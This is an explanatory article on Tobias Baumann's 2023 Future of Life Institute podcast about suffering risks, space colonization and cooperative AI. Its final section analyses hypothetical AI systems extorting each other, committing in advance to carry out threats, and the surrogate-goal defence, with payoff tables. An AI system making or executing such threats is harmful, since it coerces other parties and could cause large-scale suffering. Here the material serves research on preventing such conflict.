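# Tobias Baumann on space colonization and cooperative AI: the 2023 Future of Life Institute Podcast interview

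## What is the interview about, and what are suffering risks?

The Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a podcast interview about the worst futures humanity might bring about and what people alive now could do to prevent them. The Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants and campaigns on threats to humanity's long-term future, released it on 9 March 2023. Gus Docker, the podcast's host and director, interviews Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a small research nonprofit. The episode's six chapters cover suffering risks, space colonization (from 02:50), moral circle expansion (10:12), cooperative artificial intelligence (19:14), how to influence governments (36:19), and whether people can reduce suffering at all (39:34).

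Moral circle expansion means widening the set of beings whose welfare people take into account. Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems' interactions with each other and with people go well when their interests partly conflict. Docker and Baumann discuss it for 17 minutes, more than twice as long as they discuss space colonization.

The interview is the second of two. The Future of Life Institute released the first, *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering* (the "first conversation" below), a week earlier, on 2 March. It covers the possibility that computer systems might come to feel pain and the difficulty of reducing suffering in the distant future. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Tobias Baumann Discusses S-Risks & Avoiding the Worst on FLI Podcast* presents the episodes as two parts of one wide-ranging discussion. A machine-generated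 transcript covers all of the first conversation but only the opening 6 minutes and 43 seconds of the interview.

### Baumann, the Center and the book

Baumann worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and researched cooperative AI at University College London, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page. He came to his current subject through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the uses of money and time that do the most good. In 2020 he founded the Center with Magnus Vinding, the author of several books on the ethics of suffering.

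Baumann's own book, *Avoiding the Worst: How to Prevent a Moral Catastrophe*, came out in October 2022, a few months before the podcast. When he announced it, he said that no single, comprehensive introduction to suffering risks existed, and that he was writing mainly for effective altruists who already cared about the long-term future. The 105-page book first describes what the worst futures might look like. It then asks whether people should concentrate on preventing them, with a chapter on cognitive biases, and ends with remedies: moral advocacy, better politics and the handling of new technologies. Most of the interview's chapters have a counterpart in the book.

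Baumann restated his position in late 2025 in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, a post that invited applications to a six-week introductory course. Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose*, which Baumann had mentioned on the podcast as a plan, appeared in 2026. Late that year, the Center announced an essay competition on space expansion and future suffering in its *Essay contest* post. It also published a list of open research questions about AI and space. The Center, which has the equivalent of about three full-time staff, began raising $100,000 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. The two subjects in the 2023 interview's title have thus become the Center's main research plans.

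### What counts as a suffering risk

In both episodes, Baumann defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a possible future with suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. When Docker asked why anyone should focus on such futures, Baumann said the answer was more or less self-explanatory, since they would be extremely bad.

Under the definition in Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018), a suffering risk must involve several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more suffering than currently exists. Factory farming therefore does not qualify, although the meat industry kills roughly 70 billion land animals a year. An older definition, in David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), instead compares the harm with the suffering that we should expect in the future and could still influence. If the future is likely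 to be enormous, a catastrophe involving a thousand times as much suffering as there is on Earth today would qualify under Baumann's definition but might still be minor by Althaus and Gloor's.

Baumann said in the first conversation that the exact threshold matters little, because it is clear enough what kind of future he means. The philosopher Mat Rozas (2023) was more concerned about it in *Review of the book*. Rozas finds it odd that the rise of industrial animal farming should not count as an s-risk that came true, and would prefer to define s-risks in terms of "substantial" suffering. Rozas also gives the counterexample of a civilization spread across the universe in which every life is wonderful apart from a few minutes of very mild discomfort. Added up over enough individuals, that discomfort is astronomical, so the definition makes this happy future a grave s-risk. Baumann's 2025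 wording, *severe* suffering on an astronomical scale, excludes this case but requires a line between mild and severe suffering.

### Why survival is not enough

Discussion of humanity's long-term prospects usually centres on existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term for an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. Extinction is the obvious case. But a civilization can survive, spread and prosper by its own lights and still contain vast suffering, for instance among animals or artificial minds whose interests it ignores. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, sorts the possibilities like this:

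| | S-risk | No s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | AI that escapes human control | An empty universe |
| **No existential risk** | Suffering subroutines | Utopia |

"Suffering subroutines" are component programs that do useful work for a larger computer system and suffer in the process. A civilization that ran them could be rich and stable, and its members could be proud of it. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so hardly anyone would say that civilization had lost its potential. Yet there would be more than a quadrillion victims for every person now alive.

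Baumann concedes that the line between s-risks and existential risks depends partly on values. Someone who thinks humanity's "potential" means a future free of severe suffering will regard every s-risk as an existential risk too.

### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

Baumann divides s-risks by how the suffering comes about. *Incidental* s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching a goal causes suffering as a by-product, and the people or systems responsible either do not care or will not accept a less efficient method that causes less suffering. Factory farming has this structure on a smaller scale. Chickens suffer because the methods that harm them are the cheapest way to produce meat, not because farmers want to hurt them. A future economy might treat artificial minds the same way, if such minds can suffer.

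*Agential* s-risks involve someone who wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge. They also include threats that one side carries out in a conflict, including a conflict between AI systems. Baumann's example on the podcast was a permanent dictatorship over the whole Earth, led by a future Hitler with advanced technology. In *Facing Up to the Worst*, however, he points out that a dystopia becomes an s-risk only when its suffering reaches astronomical scale, for example by spreading to other planets. By that definition, a tyranny over the human beings on one planet might not qualify.

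*Natural* s-risks do not require a powerful agent. Most sentient beings on Earth are wild animals, and many of them live with hunger, disease, injury and predators. If such lives were common on other planets, the total suffering would be astronomical. Baumann worries least about this kind of s-risk, because astronomers have found no sign of alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. If humans took wildlife to other planets, he would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

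He warns that the s-risks people can describe today may be a small fraction of the whole, just as medieval scholars could not have foreseen the atomic bomb. Vivid examples also mislead, since listeners who find one far-fetched tend to dismiss the entire category. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues in a recent post, *Non-Negligible*, that s-risks could arise by many independent routes, so the chance that at least one happens is higher than the chance of any single one. With ten independent routes at 1% each, the combined chance is about 9.6%. But several of the routes need the same condition, such as large-scale expansion into space, and would all fail without it, so the true figure would be lower.

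### The premises, and who can accept them

In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) bases the case for making s-risks a top priority on three premises: longtermism, a suffering focus and a worst-case focus. A person can hold one of these without the others.

*Longtermism* is the view that people who want to do good should focus on improving the long-term future rather than on helping those alive now or soon. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* splits this view into a moral claim and a factual one. The moral claim is that future beings matter and that most of the beings anyone could affect will live in the future. The factual claim, which is much easier to doubt, is that people today can predictably improve those lives.

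Longtermists often reason with *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster a million times as bad as some present harm then counts as much as a thousand certain harms of that kind. According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at no less than 0.001. Rozas objects that this reasoning leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, where any probability above zero, however tiny, determines a person's priorities if the imagined disaster is large enough. Docker raised the same worry in the first conversation. Baumann agreed that the danger is real, and said that he would take speculative ideas seriously "but also not too seriously" and would not abandon work on present suffering. One in a thousand is not a tiny probability by the standards of this debate. The objection is stronger if Baumann's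 minimum is too high, or if any given effort has only a minute chance of averting the disaster.

*Suffering-focused ethics* is a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. Some adherents give suffering more weight, so that it takes a great deal of happiness to make up for a little agony. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the most severe suffering. Still others believe that creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

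The opposing position is classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally and aims for the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. A classical utilitarian can be a longtermist and agree that s-risks would be terrible. They can also accept the *worst-case focus*, the claim that the best way to reduce future suffering is to prevent particularly bad outcomes, because this claim depends on how suffering is likely to be distributed across possible futures. Baumann himself listed the worst-case focus among the open questions in 2025. But a classical utilitarian need not accept that preventing s-risks should come before preventing extinction, since the happiness of a large and flourishing future might outweigh the danger.

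Baumann's FAQ uses two ratios to identify where people disagree, a method he credits to Althaus. The first, *N*, reflects a person's values and is the number of units of happiness they think it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. The second, *E*, is a forecast of how many units of suffering the future will contain for each unit of happiness. When *N* × *E* is greater than 1, the expected future is bad on balance by that person's values, and merely ensuring that there is a future loses its appeal. Suppose the future holds a hundred units of happiness for every unit of suffering, so that *E* is 0.01. For a classical utilitarian, *N* is 1, so the product is 0.01 and the future looks very good. For someone whose *N* is 1,000, the product is 10, so the same future contains ten times as much suffering as its happiness can make up for. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective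 altruists had privately estimated a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering, which Althaus and Gloor thought far too optimistic. Anyone who accepts that estimate would need an *N* above a million to consider the future bad on balance.

The best use of the next dollar depends on both the product and how much the dollar can change. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which counts against prioritizing them for anyone who expects the future to be good. But very few people work on s-risks, so the most useful projects may not have been started, and steering away from the worst outcomes may be easier than securing an excellent one. A classical utilitarian could therefore support some work on s-risks without changing any moral view. To put s-risks first, they would need either a pessimistic forecast about the future or unusually good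 evidence that the work succeeds.

### Why so few people work on it

Baumann thinks the subject gets less attention than it deserves, and in the first conversation he attributed much of this to psychology. People tend to believe what they would like to be true, and everyone would like the future to turn out well by default. They also avoid thinking about atrocities, present or future, and in his experience s-risks are unpleasant to talk about. People are also insensitive to numbers. The pain of one individual can move them more than the hypothetical pain of a trillion, and helping 10 beings out of 10 feels more satisfying than helping 11 out of 1,000, even though the second helps more beings.

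Docker suggested another bias, that people round a 1% risk down to zero. Baumann was not convinced, because people also worry about very unlikely catastrophes. He gave most weight to the tendency to look away. Althaus and Gloor had proposed a similar list in 2016, which included a motive Baumann did not mention. They argued that work against extinction also serves people's wish to protect themselves and their families, whereas the victims of an s-risk may be distant and strange minds that arouse little empathy.

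These guesses are plausible, but Baumann cited no measurements to support them on the podcast. They also don't show that s-risks deserve more attention, since people would avoid thinking about a horrifying scenario whether or not it was likely. Baumann seemed aware of this problem. He said it might be "a bit arrogant" to declare everyone else biased, and that perhaps s-risks really are very unlikely or nobody can do anything about them. He added that bias could also push the other way, because science-fiction scenarios are more exciting to think about than practical work. Some of the neglect may come from a different view of how much happiness is worth rather than from bias. In *Facing Up to the Worst*, he called it "perfectly legitimate" for participants in the Center's course to conclude that s-risks are too unlikely or too hard to prevent to be a top priority, as long as they have first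 examined how the worst outcomes could come about and what might stop them.

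## Would expansion into space multiply suffering, and is it likely?

Baumann worries about space colonization mainly because of its scale. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that a civilization spread across many stars or galaxies could be a million or a billion times larger than today's. Even if its members caused only the kinds of suffering that people cause now, the total would amount to an s-risk. A few outposts or asteroid mines would not have this effect, because they would barely change the number of beings who can suffer.

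When Docker asked whether all the worst futures involve space, Baumann replied that futures with large-scale colonization might deserve the most attention, even if they are not the most probable, because they are so much bigger than the others. He did not claim that large-scale expansion is likely.

### How far the numbers carry the argument

An example with invented numbers shows how this expected-value reasoning works. Suppose a future confined to Earth is certain and contains one unit of suffering. A future a million times larger would contain a million units, so a 1% chance of it amounts to 10,000 units of expected suffering, 10,000 times as much as the certain future.

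But suffering gives people a reason to act only if they can do something about it. Suppose a year's work could prevent 1% of the suffering in the Earth-only future, or 0.01 units. If people's influence over the larger future is a million times weaker, the same work would prevent only a hundred-millionth of its suffering. The expected suffering in that future is 10,000 units, so the expected benefit is 0.0001 units, and working on the Earth-only future is 100 times better. The table gives the result for other cases, still with a 1% chance of expansion.

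| Influence over the larger future | Future a million times larger | Future a billion times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Same as over the Earth-only future | Space wins, 10,000 to 1 | Space wins, 10 million to 1 |
| 10,000 times weaker | Even | Space wins, 1,000 to 1 |
| A million times weaker | Earth wins, 100 to 1 | Space wins, 10 to 1 |

In the Future of Life Institute's first conversation, Baumann said that if the future holds a million or a billion times as many individuals as the present, their number outweighs the difficulty of knowing how to help them. He called the argument objectively good, though he understood why it leaves some people unsatisfied. Whether it works depends on how quickly influence fades, which he did not estimate. A civilization a million times larger also has a million times as many people deciding how it develops, nearly all of whom will act after everyone alive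 now. But people who live before the first settlements might set rules that every colony inherits.

### Happiness would grow too

If the mix of good and bad lives stayed the same, a civilization a million times larger would also contain a million times as much happiness. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Gottlieb (2023) points out that expansion almost automatically increases suffering, since nearly every life contains some. Gottlieb would call the result a suffering catastrophe only if lives were, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. Copying today's world across the galaxy would therefore be a catastrophe by Baumann's definition but not by Gottlieb's.

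Growth alone does not change the ratio of happiness to suffering, so it does not change the product *N* × *E* introduced above. People who put the product above 1 will think that expansion makes a bad future a million times worse, while those who put it below 1 will think that it makes a good future a million times better. The argument from scale therefore cannot show that expansion would be bad. But it gives both groups a reason to care about how well a spacefaring civilization treats its members, because expansion would repeat any flaw on an enormous scale.

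The mix might not stay the same. Baumann has argued that factory farming grows with the human population, since more people eat more meat. Gottlieb expects the opposite in space. Raising chickens, pigs and cows in a space colony would be impractical, so settlers would have a strong reason to perfect meat grown from cells, which people on Earth could then eat too. Gottlieb admits that this covers only one kind of suffering. Settlement could also create new kinds, and Gottlieb discusses an example from the researcher Marko Kovic in which 2 billion people on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and half a million people on Mars suffer from radiation damage and diseases of muscle and bone. Gottlieb answers that if these lives are still worth living, most moral theories will rank this future above one in which the settlers never existed, though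 many suffering-focused views would not.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) judges that space colonization is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. He still advises people who want to reduce suffering not to oppose colonization. Many others care deeply about humanity's spread into space, so he proposes a trade in which they get to pursue it and accept stronger safeguards against suffering in return.

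### Pascal's mugging

The charge of fanaticism also applies to the argument from scale. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You hardly believe it, but however low you set the probability, the stranger can name a reward big enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Docker extended this in the first conversation by asking about infinite happiness or infinite suffering. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a one-in-a-trillion chance would count as much as a near certainty, and comparing expected values could no longer rank the options.

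Baumann answered that people should treat speculative ideas with some skepticism and not abandon present problems. Docker summed this up as a portfolio of causes in which future suffering currently has too small a share, and Baumann agreed. Baumann specializes in s-risks because many people already work on the other causes.

This is sensible advice, but Baumann does not say how small a probability has to be before people may ignore it. Someone who strictly maximized expected value would divide their effort only if each extra hour on s-risks achieved less than the one before. Baumann's point about neglected work is consistent with this, but his caution about speculative scenarios is not, because it gives them less weight than their estimated probability and size would imply. He seems to trust expected-value estimates enough to choose a career by them, without letting them settle every question.

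### Why would anyone go?

The 1% in the example above was arbitrary. In the interview, Baumann said he was fairly sceptical that large-scale colonization will happen, though not confident either way. He could not see the motive, since Earth is nowhere near running out of room. He asked why Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, needs to go to Mars, "a barren wasteland with weird gravity and no atmosphere". Mars does have an atmosphere, but it is far too thin to breathe.

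He had worked this out in more detail in *Thoughts on space colonisation*, a May 2020 post that compares two earlier frontiers, the Americas and Antarctica. Crossing the Atlantic was expensive but affordable, and the Americas were about as hospitable as Europe. Europeans went for "God, gold, and glory", and many hoped to make their fortune. Even so, settlement took centuries and some colonies failed. Antarctica, which explorers first sighted in 1820, costs about as much to reach. People could live there, but hardly anyone wants to. Two centuries later, it has a few research stations.

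Baumann thinks space resembles Antarctica, but without the breathable air and normal gravity. He adds that land itself is not scarce, since anyone who travels 30 miles from central London in any direction will find unused land. People pay for land close to jobs, resources and other people, and a space colony is by definition far from all of these.

Docker suggested survival as a better motive than adventure. He argued that even if humanity brought nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI under control, an asteroid or a supervolcano could eventually destroy a species confined to one planet. Baumann answered that a bunker in Antarctica might be enough of a refuge, since Earth would probably be more habitable than Mars even after a nuclear war. He added that the need for a refuge is a reason to have "an outpost somewhere", not to colonize every planet.

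The second answer is stronger. A bunker would not help if something destroyed the whole planet, and a settlement that could outlive Earth would have to be much more than a research station. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Martian colony would need at least a hundred years before it could feed a million people. But a million people would add only about one part in 8,000 to today's population, far less than the growth Baumann worries about. Gottlieb also notes that more distant colonies offer better protection because fewer disasters could reach both them and Earth, although hostile AI probably could. That is some reason to go further than Mars, but a few well-separated colonies would provide most of the benefit.

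### Expansion without settlers

The 2020 post also lists ways Baumann's scepticism could be wrong. Future actors, particularly advanced AI systems, might want the vast amounts of matter and energy in space, which they could collect without many people living there. Baumann was cautious even about this, because mining and energy production make up a small part of today's economy. Values could also change, so that people try to create as many happy beings as possible. Or competition could reward whoever multiplies fastest, whether by having children, copying digital minds or building worker robots, until land became scarce.

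Spreading wild animals or digital "life forms" might be much cheaper than settling people, so it might happen even if human colonies never do. Baumann concludes that the danger lies in having technology that can cause suffering on a huge scale, regardless of the number of people or colonies. This is a different emphasis from the podcast, where he spoke mostly about a growing population. For example, computers running suffering minds across an otherwise lifeless planet would be an s-risk even if no people lived there.

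Since the interview, companies have begun to act on the first of these possibilities. On 2 February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX was merging with xAI, his AI company. According to Fortune (2026), he estimated that space would become the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years, and said income from orbital data centers would pay for "self-growing bases on the Moon". He also described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun".

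Three days earlier, SpaceX had applied to launch up to a million solar-powered data-center satellites. The company called them a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all the power of its star, according to a notice from the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). At least eight other companies have similar plans. China wants an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), which adds that the US authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all million satellites.

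Computing thus provides the kind of commercial motive Baumann could not find, but so far only for putting machines in orbit around Earth. The satellites will serve customers on the ground, so they will stay near existing infrastructure, as one would expect from his remarks about useful space. Even a million of them, each using a full megawatt, would consume only about one part in 400 trillion of the Sun's output. The industry would move farther out only if demand for computing outgrew the sunlight available near Earth. Whether more computing would mean more suffering depends on whether the programs can feel anything. Baumann thought in 2023 that the language models of the time probably could not.

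Plans for settlers remain on the scale of outposts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Musk prioritised building a city on the Moon over one on Mars, saying that the Moon might take less than 10 years and Mars more than 20. He said his priority was "securing the future of civilisation", according to Dawn's *SpaceX prioritises lunar ‘self-growing city’ over Mars project* (2026). This is Docker's refuge motive, and Baumann's reply to it still applies. The US government wants to land astronauts on the Moon by 2028 and start work on a permanent outpost there by 2030, but The Space Review notes that its policy mentions Mars only in passing.

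### Would the colonies go to war?

The argument so far assumes that settlers would carry on much as people do now, but the philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile P. Torres) argued in 2018 that they would do worse, and summarized the case that year in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*. Populations on different worlds would diverge biologically through natural selection, and even more through deliberate changes to their bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too. Eventually they would find it hard to understand each other, and some might doubt that the others were conscious at all. Each side would then arm itself out of caution and see the other's weapons as preparation for an attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

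On Earth, states keep the peace among their citizens by holding a monopoly on force, an arrangement the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks interstellar distances rule this out in space. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light-years away, and Earth would wait another 20 years to hear that it had arrived. Torres also doubts that deterrence would work. Among so many civilizations, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish, and a sufficiently powerful first strike could leave nobody to retaliate. A peaceful civilization might therefore attack first out of fear.

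Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astrophysicist, replied in the journal that had published Torres's full argument. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) agrees that any strategy for humanity's future in space should take s-risks into account, but finds this picture of war unconvincing. He argues that attackers would have to send forces across enormous distances, while defenders could gather theirs at home and destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Anyone who wanted resources could instead go to one of billions of undefended stars. He also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the stars of the Milky Way, similar to the galaxy-destroying weapons Torres imagines, would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

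He adds that technology will make people more diverse on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach. If diversity leads to war, staying on Earth would not keep us safe, and the logical remedy would be to suppress diversity everywhere. John Danaher, who writes about the philosophy of technology, argues in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) that Hobbes's trap arises only when rivals compete for the same scarce things, and that colonies 200 light-years apart would have little to compete for.

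These are good reasons to doubt that interstellar war is the default. Ćirković is less convincing when he argues that beings who are no longer biological will no longer be aggressive. He concedes that differences in goals or ideology could still cause conflict, then places the burden of proof on Torres. He also compares delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars with those in ancient empires. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's study of the Roman, Mongol, Russian and British empires, which suggests that governments cannot function if messages take more than about three months to arrive. A message to Mars would arrive well within that limit, but one to even the nearest star would take far longer.

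War would also not necessarily cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Much of Torres's *Nautilus* article is about annihilation, and a civilization that dies instantly does not suffer. A long conflict or a cruel regime that outsiders cannot stop would be worse. The distances that protect peaceful colonies from invasion would also keep outsiders from intervening in a colony that tortures its own inhabitants.

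### Agreeing on rules before anyone leaves

Baumann had based a proposal on that problem in January 2020. He argued that humanity should decide how to govern space before large-scale settlement begins, because afterwards it may be too late. The nearest star is about 4.3 light-years away, so a message and its reply would take about 8.6 years at the speed of light. If Earth learned of an atrocity there and sent a ship at a quarter of that speed, help would arrive more than 21 years after the event. Baumann therefore suggested that each colony might have to bring its own means of monitoring and enforcement from the start.

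There is little existing law to build on. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows every nation to explore and use space and forbids any nation to claim sovereignty over it, but it has no rules on how settlements should share resources or who may intervene in them. The later Moon Treaty, which would have placed celestial bodies under international jurisdiction, never gained wide support. Baumann feared that this lack of rules would encourage a race to grab resources. He also opposed the simplest solution, giving each party its own territory and leaving it alone, because then nobody could stop a moral catastrophe inside someone else's borders.

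Baumann sketched three alternatives. Owners could keep property rights, but other parties could veto a use if enough of them considered it malicious. A central authority could permit particular uses of particular resources, much as local governments grant planning permission for buildings. Or humanity could hold space in common, under democratic control. He offered these as first ideas, and all of them depend on enforcement that works over interstellar distances. A system strong enough to enforce good rules in every colony could also enforce a tyrant's rules, so a mistake in the original design might be very hard to correct.

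The main objection is that later powers would ignore any rules people agree on now. One reader compared such rules to the treaties between the United States and Native American peoples, which lasted only until settlers wanted the land badly enough to find an excuse to break them. The same reader acknowledged that countries often respect the rules of war, at least in name. Baumann had already acknowledged that powerful AI might override existing laws, but he thought early rules had a fair chance of lasting or setting a precedent if change came gradually. He also thought a small group might have unusually large influence, because few companies or governments had a stake in the distant future of space.

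That opportunity may be closing, at least in orbit. A single national regulator, the FCC, has now approved a million satellites and ruled that their effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told *Newsweek* that international law was not designed for constellations this large, and that decisions with global consequences need more than domestic licensing.

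In 2020, within months of making the proposal, Baumann told its readers that he had become more sceptical about large-scale settlement happening anytime soon. This weakens his case for urgency, which relied partly on the chance that people would begin settling other planets within the next few centuries. His doubt matters less for rules about what companies may run on computers in space, since those computers don't need settlers.

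## How could conflict between AI systems cause suffering, and could research prevent it?

Conflict between AI systems could also happen without settlers. The interview transcript ends before this subject, so the best record of Baumann's views is his set of articles about threats, starting with *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* in 2017.

Baumann's main concern is extortion. An AI system that controls money or infrastructure is worth extorting, and other AI systems might try. The most effective threat is aimed at whatever the target values most. If a system has learned what people want and acts on it, a rival might threaten to kill people. If the target most wants to prevent suffering, the rival has a reason to threaten to cause as much of it as possible. A summary of the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on AI conflict calls this "a very clear path" from extortion to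 s-risks.

But a threat would lead to astronomical suffering only if the threatener could produce suffering on that scale, the target cared about it, and the threat failed, since nobody needs to carry out a threat that has worked. A dispute between two trading systems that care only about profit would not meet the first two conditions. The second condition poses a problem for people who share Baumann's values, because extortionists would have a reason to threaten a powerful AI system that cared about suffering.

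### Why loyal systems could still clash

Caspar Oesterheld, a game theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the typical problem on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about research on AI risk. Two companies or governments each build an AI system. The systems then deal with each other, and both could gain by cooperating, but their interests partly conflict. Oesterheld's high-stakes example is a territorial dispute between nuclear powers in which AI systems make some of the decisions.

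AI systems that serve their owners faithfully can still come into conflict if the owners want the same territory. Filan asked why people could not just build very capable AI that does what they want and let it work out how to avoid disaster. Oesterheld agreed that AI will probably solve well-defined technical problems at least as well as people do. But he thinks skill at getting good results for oneself does not guarantee good results for everyone. In what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own behaviour, yet the outcome can be terrible for all of them. Training a system to respond well to its surroundings can lead directly to such an outcome.

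Baumann is fairly optimistic about cases with one obviously good solution, where the parties mostly need a way to enforce it. He worries more about lopsided disputes with several equilibria, each better for a different side. Each side can then hold out for the one it prefers.

### Why bargaining fails

A bargaining failure leaves all parties worse off than a deal they could have reached. War is the standard example, since the two sides could have agreed on the eventual division of territory and avoided the destruction. The Effective Altruism Foundation, whose work the Center on Long-Term Risk now continues, applies two standard explanations of war to AI.

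One cause of conflict is private information. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 10, and each would lose 1 by going to war over it, whoever wins. If both know that their chances are equal, each expects to gain 4 from war, so both would prefer an even split. Now suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%. A expects 7 from war, while B, unaware of the weapon, still expects 4. These add up to 11, so no division of the prize satisfies both. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a defence. B also has reason to doubt a mere claim, because A would make it even without the weapon. If each side would lose 2 by fighting, A would expect 6 and B would expect 3, so they could reach a deal again. In one model that the Foundation discusses, a peaceful settlement is always possible only if the losses from war are large enough.

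The other explanation is that the parties cannot make credible promises. B might give up half the territory if A would then leave it alone. But the land would make A stronger, and nothing would stop A from coming back for the rest, so B may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

AI could reduce both problems, because programs can be open to inspection in a way human minds are not. The Foundation describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. The program reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and betrays otherwise. Two players who submit this program will cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one. But AI systems that can make binding promises can also commit to carrying out threats.

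### A threat in numbers

Suppose A demands 4 units of some resource from B and threatens an attack that would cost B 8 and A 1.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| B pays | +4 | −4 |
| B refuses and A backs down | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses and A attacks | −1 | −8 |

If A has not committed itself to attacking, its threat is not credible, so B should refuse. Once B refuses, attacking would gain A nothing and lower its payoff by 1, so A will back down.

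Now suppose A has programmed its system to attack automatically if B refuses, and B can verify this. B would lose 4 by giving in and 8 by refusing, so it gives in.

B could commit first by programming its own system never to pay. If A learns of this in time, it has no reason to make the threat. But if each side commits before learning what the other has done, A attacks. A then loses 1 and B loses 8, which neither side wanted.

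Both sides can reason carefully and still reach the worst outcome in the table if they guess wrong. If A has seen no commitment from B, making the threat gains it 4 if B pays and loses it 1 if B does not. A should therefore bind itself to the threat unless it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that B has already committed to refuse. B expects a threat and will lose 4 if it pays. If B commits to refuse, it loses nothing if A notices in time and 8 if A does not, so committing is worthwhile if the chance that A notices is better than even.

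On AXRP, Oesterheld described this as a race that neither side can reliably win, and Filan added that the advantage goes to whoever commits while knowing least. Offering a smaller payment doesn't settle the matter either, because if B offers 1 to be left alone, A can insist on 3, which starts a new dispute about the amount.

Threats can also be credible without special technology. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that people in experiments often reject unfair offers even when rejecting them costs money, and AI systems trained on human behaviour might do the same. A system that expects many more disputes might also carry out a threat to protect its reputation.

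### Surrogate goals

Baumann's proposal is meant to make threats harmless when they fail. B gives its AI agent a surrogate goal, an additional goal of preventing some event that B does not care about. Baumann's example is the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. The agent must treat the sphere as being as bad as the attack, a loss of 8. If A would also lose 1 by making the sphere, A can threaten to make it with the same prospects as before.

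| What B's agent does | A | B, if A threatens an attack | B, if A threatens to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | +4 | −4 | −4 |
| Refuses, and A carries out the threat | −1 | −8 | 0 |

Suppose B pays nine times in ten. A gains 3.5 on average under either threat. B loses 4.4 on average if A threatens an attack, but only 3.6 if A threatens to make the sphere. B pays equally often in both cases, so surrogate goals do not end extortion. They help only in the rare cases where the threat fails, but those cases matter most for s-risks.

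Baumann doubts that people could change their own goals in this way. He does wonder whether anger at the burning of flags and holy books works somewhat like a surrogate goal for the success of a country or religion. AI developers could build a surrogate goal into their systems from the start.

The same trick might limit the harm from a software error that reversed an AI system's goals. The system might fill its surroundings with platinum spheres instead of producing whatever its designers most wanted to prevent.

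### What could go wrong

Surrogate goals work only if A believes that B's agent really cares about preventing platinum spheres, and people usually judge what others care about by what they do. B's agent could convince A by spending its resources on preventing the spheres, but that would be wasteful. If it ignored them except when threatened, A might not believe it cared. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests that developers could avoid this trade-off by making AI systems' goals open to inspection.

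A must also find the new threat at least as attractive as the old one. If B's agent pays less often to prevent the sphere, A will go back to threatening an attack, or may punish B for changing the agent's goals. A may also know things that B does not, such as how outsiders would react to each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem mathematically. B can make up for not knowing these things by making the sphere a more tempting target, but then it will lose more to extortion. In the example, even an agent that always paid would leave B slightly better off against a single threat, with a loss of 4 instead of 4.4. But such an easy victim would attract more extortionists, and if the number of threats rose by more than 10%, B would be worse off than before.

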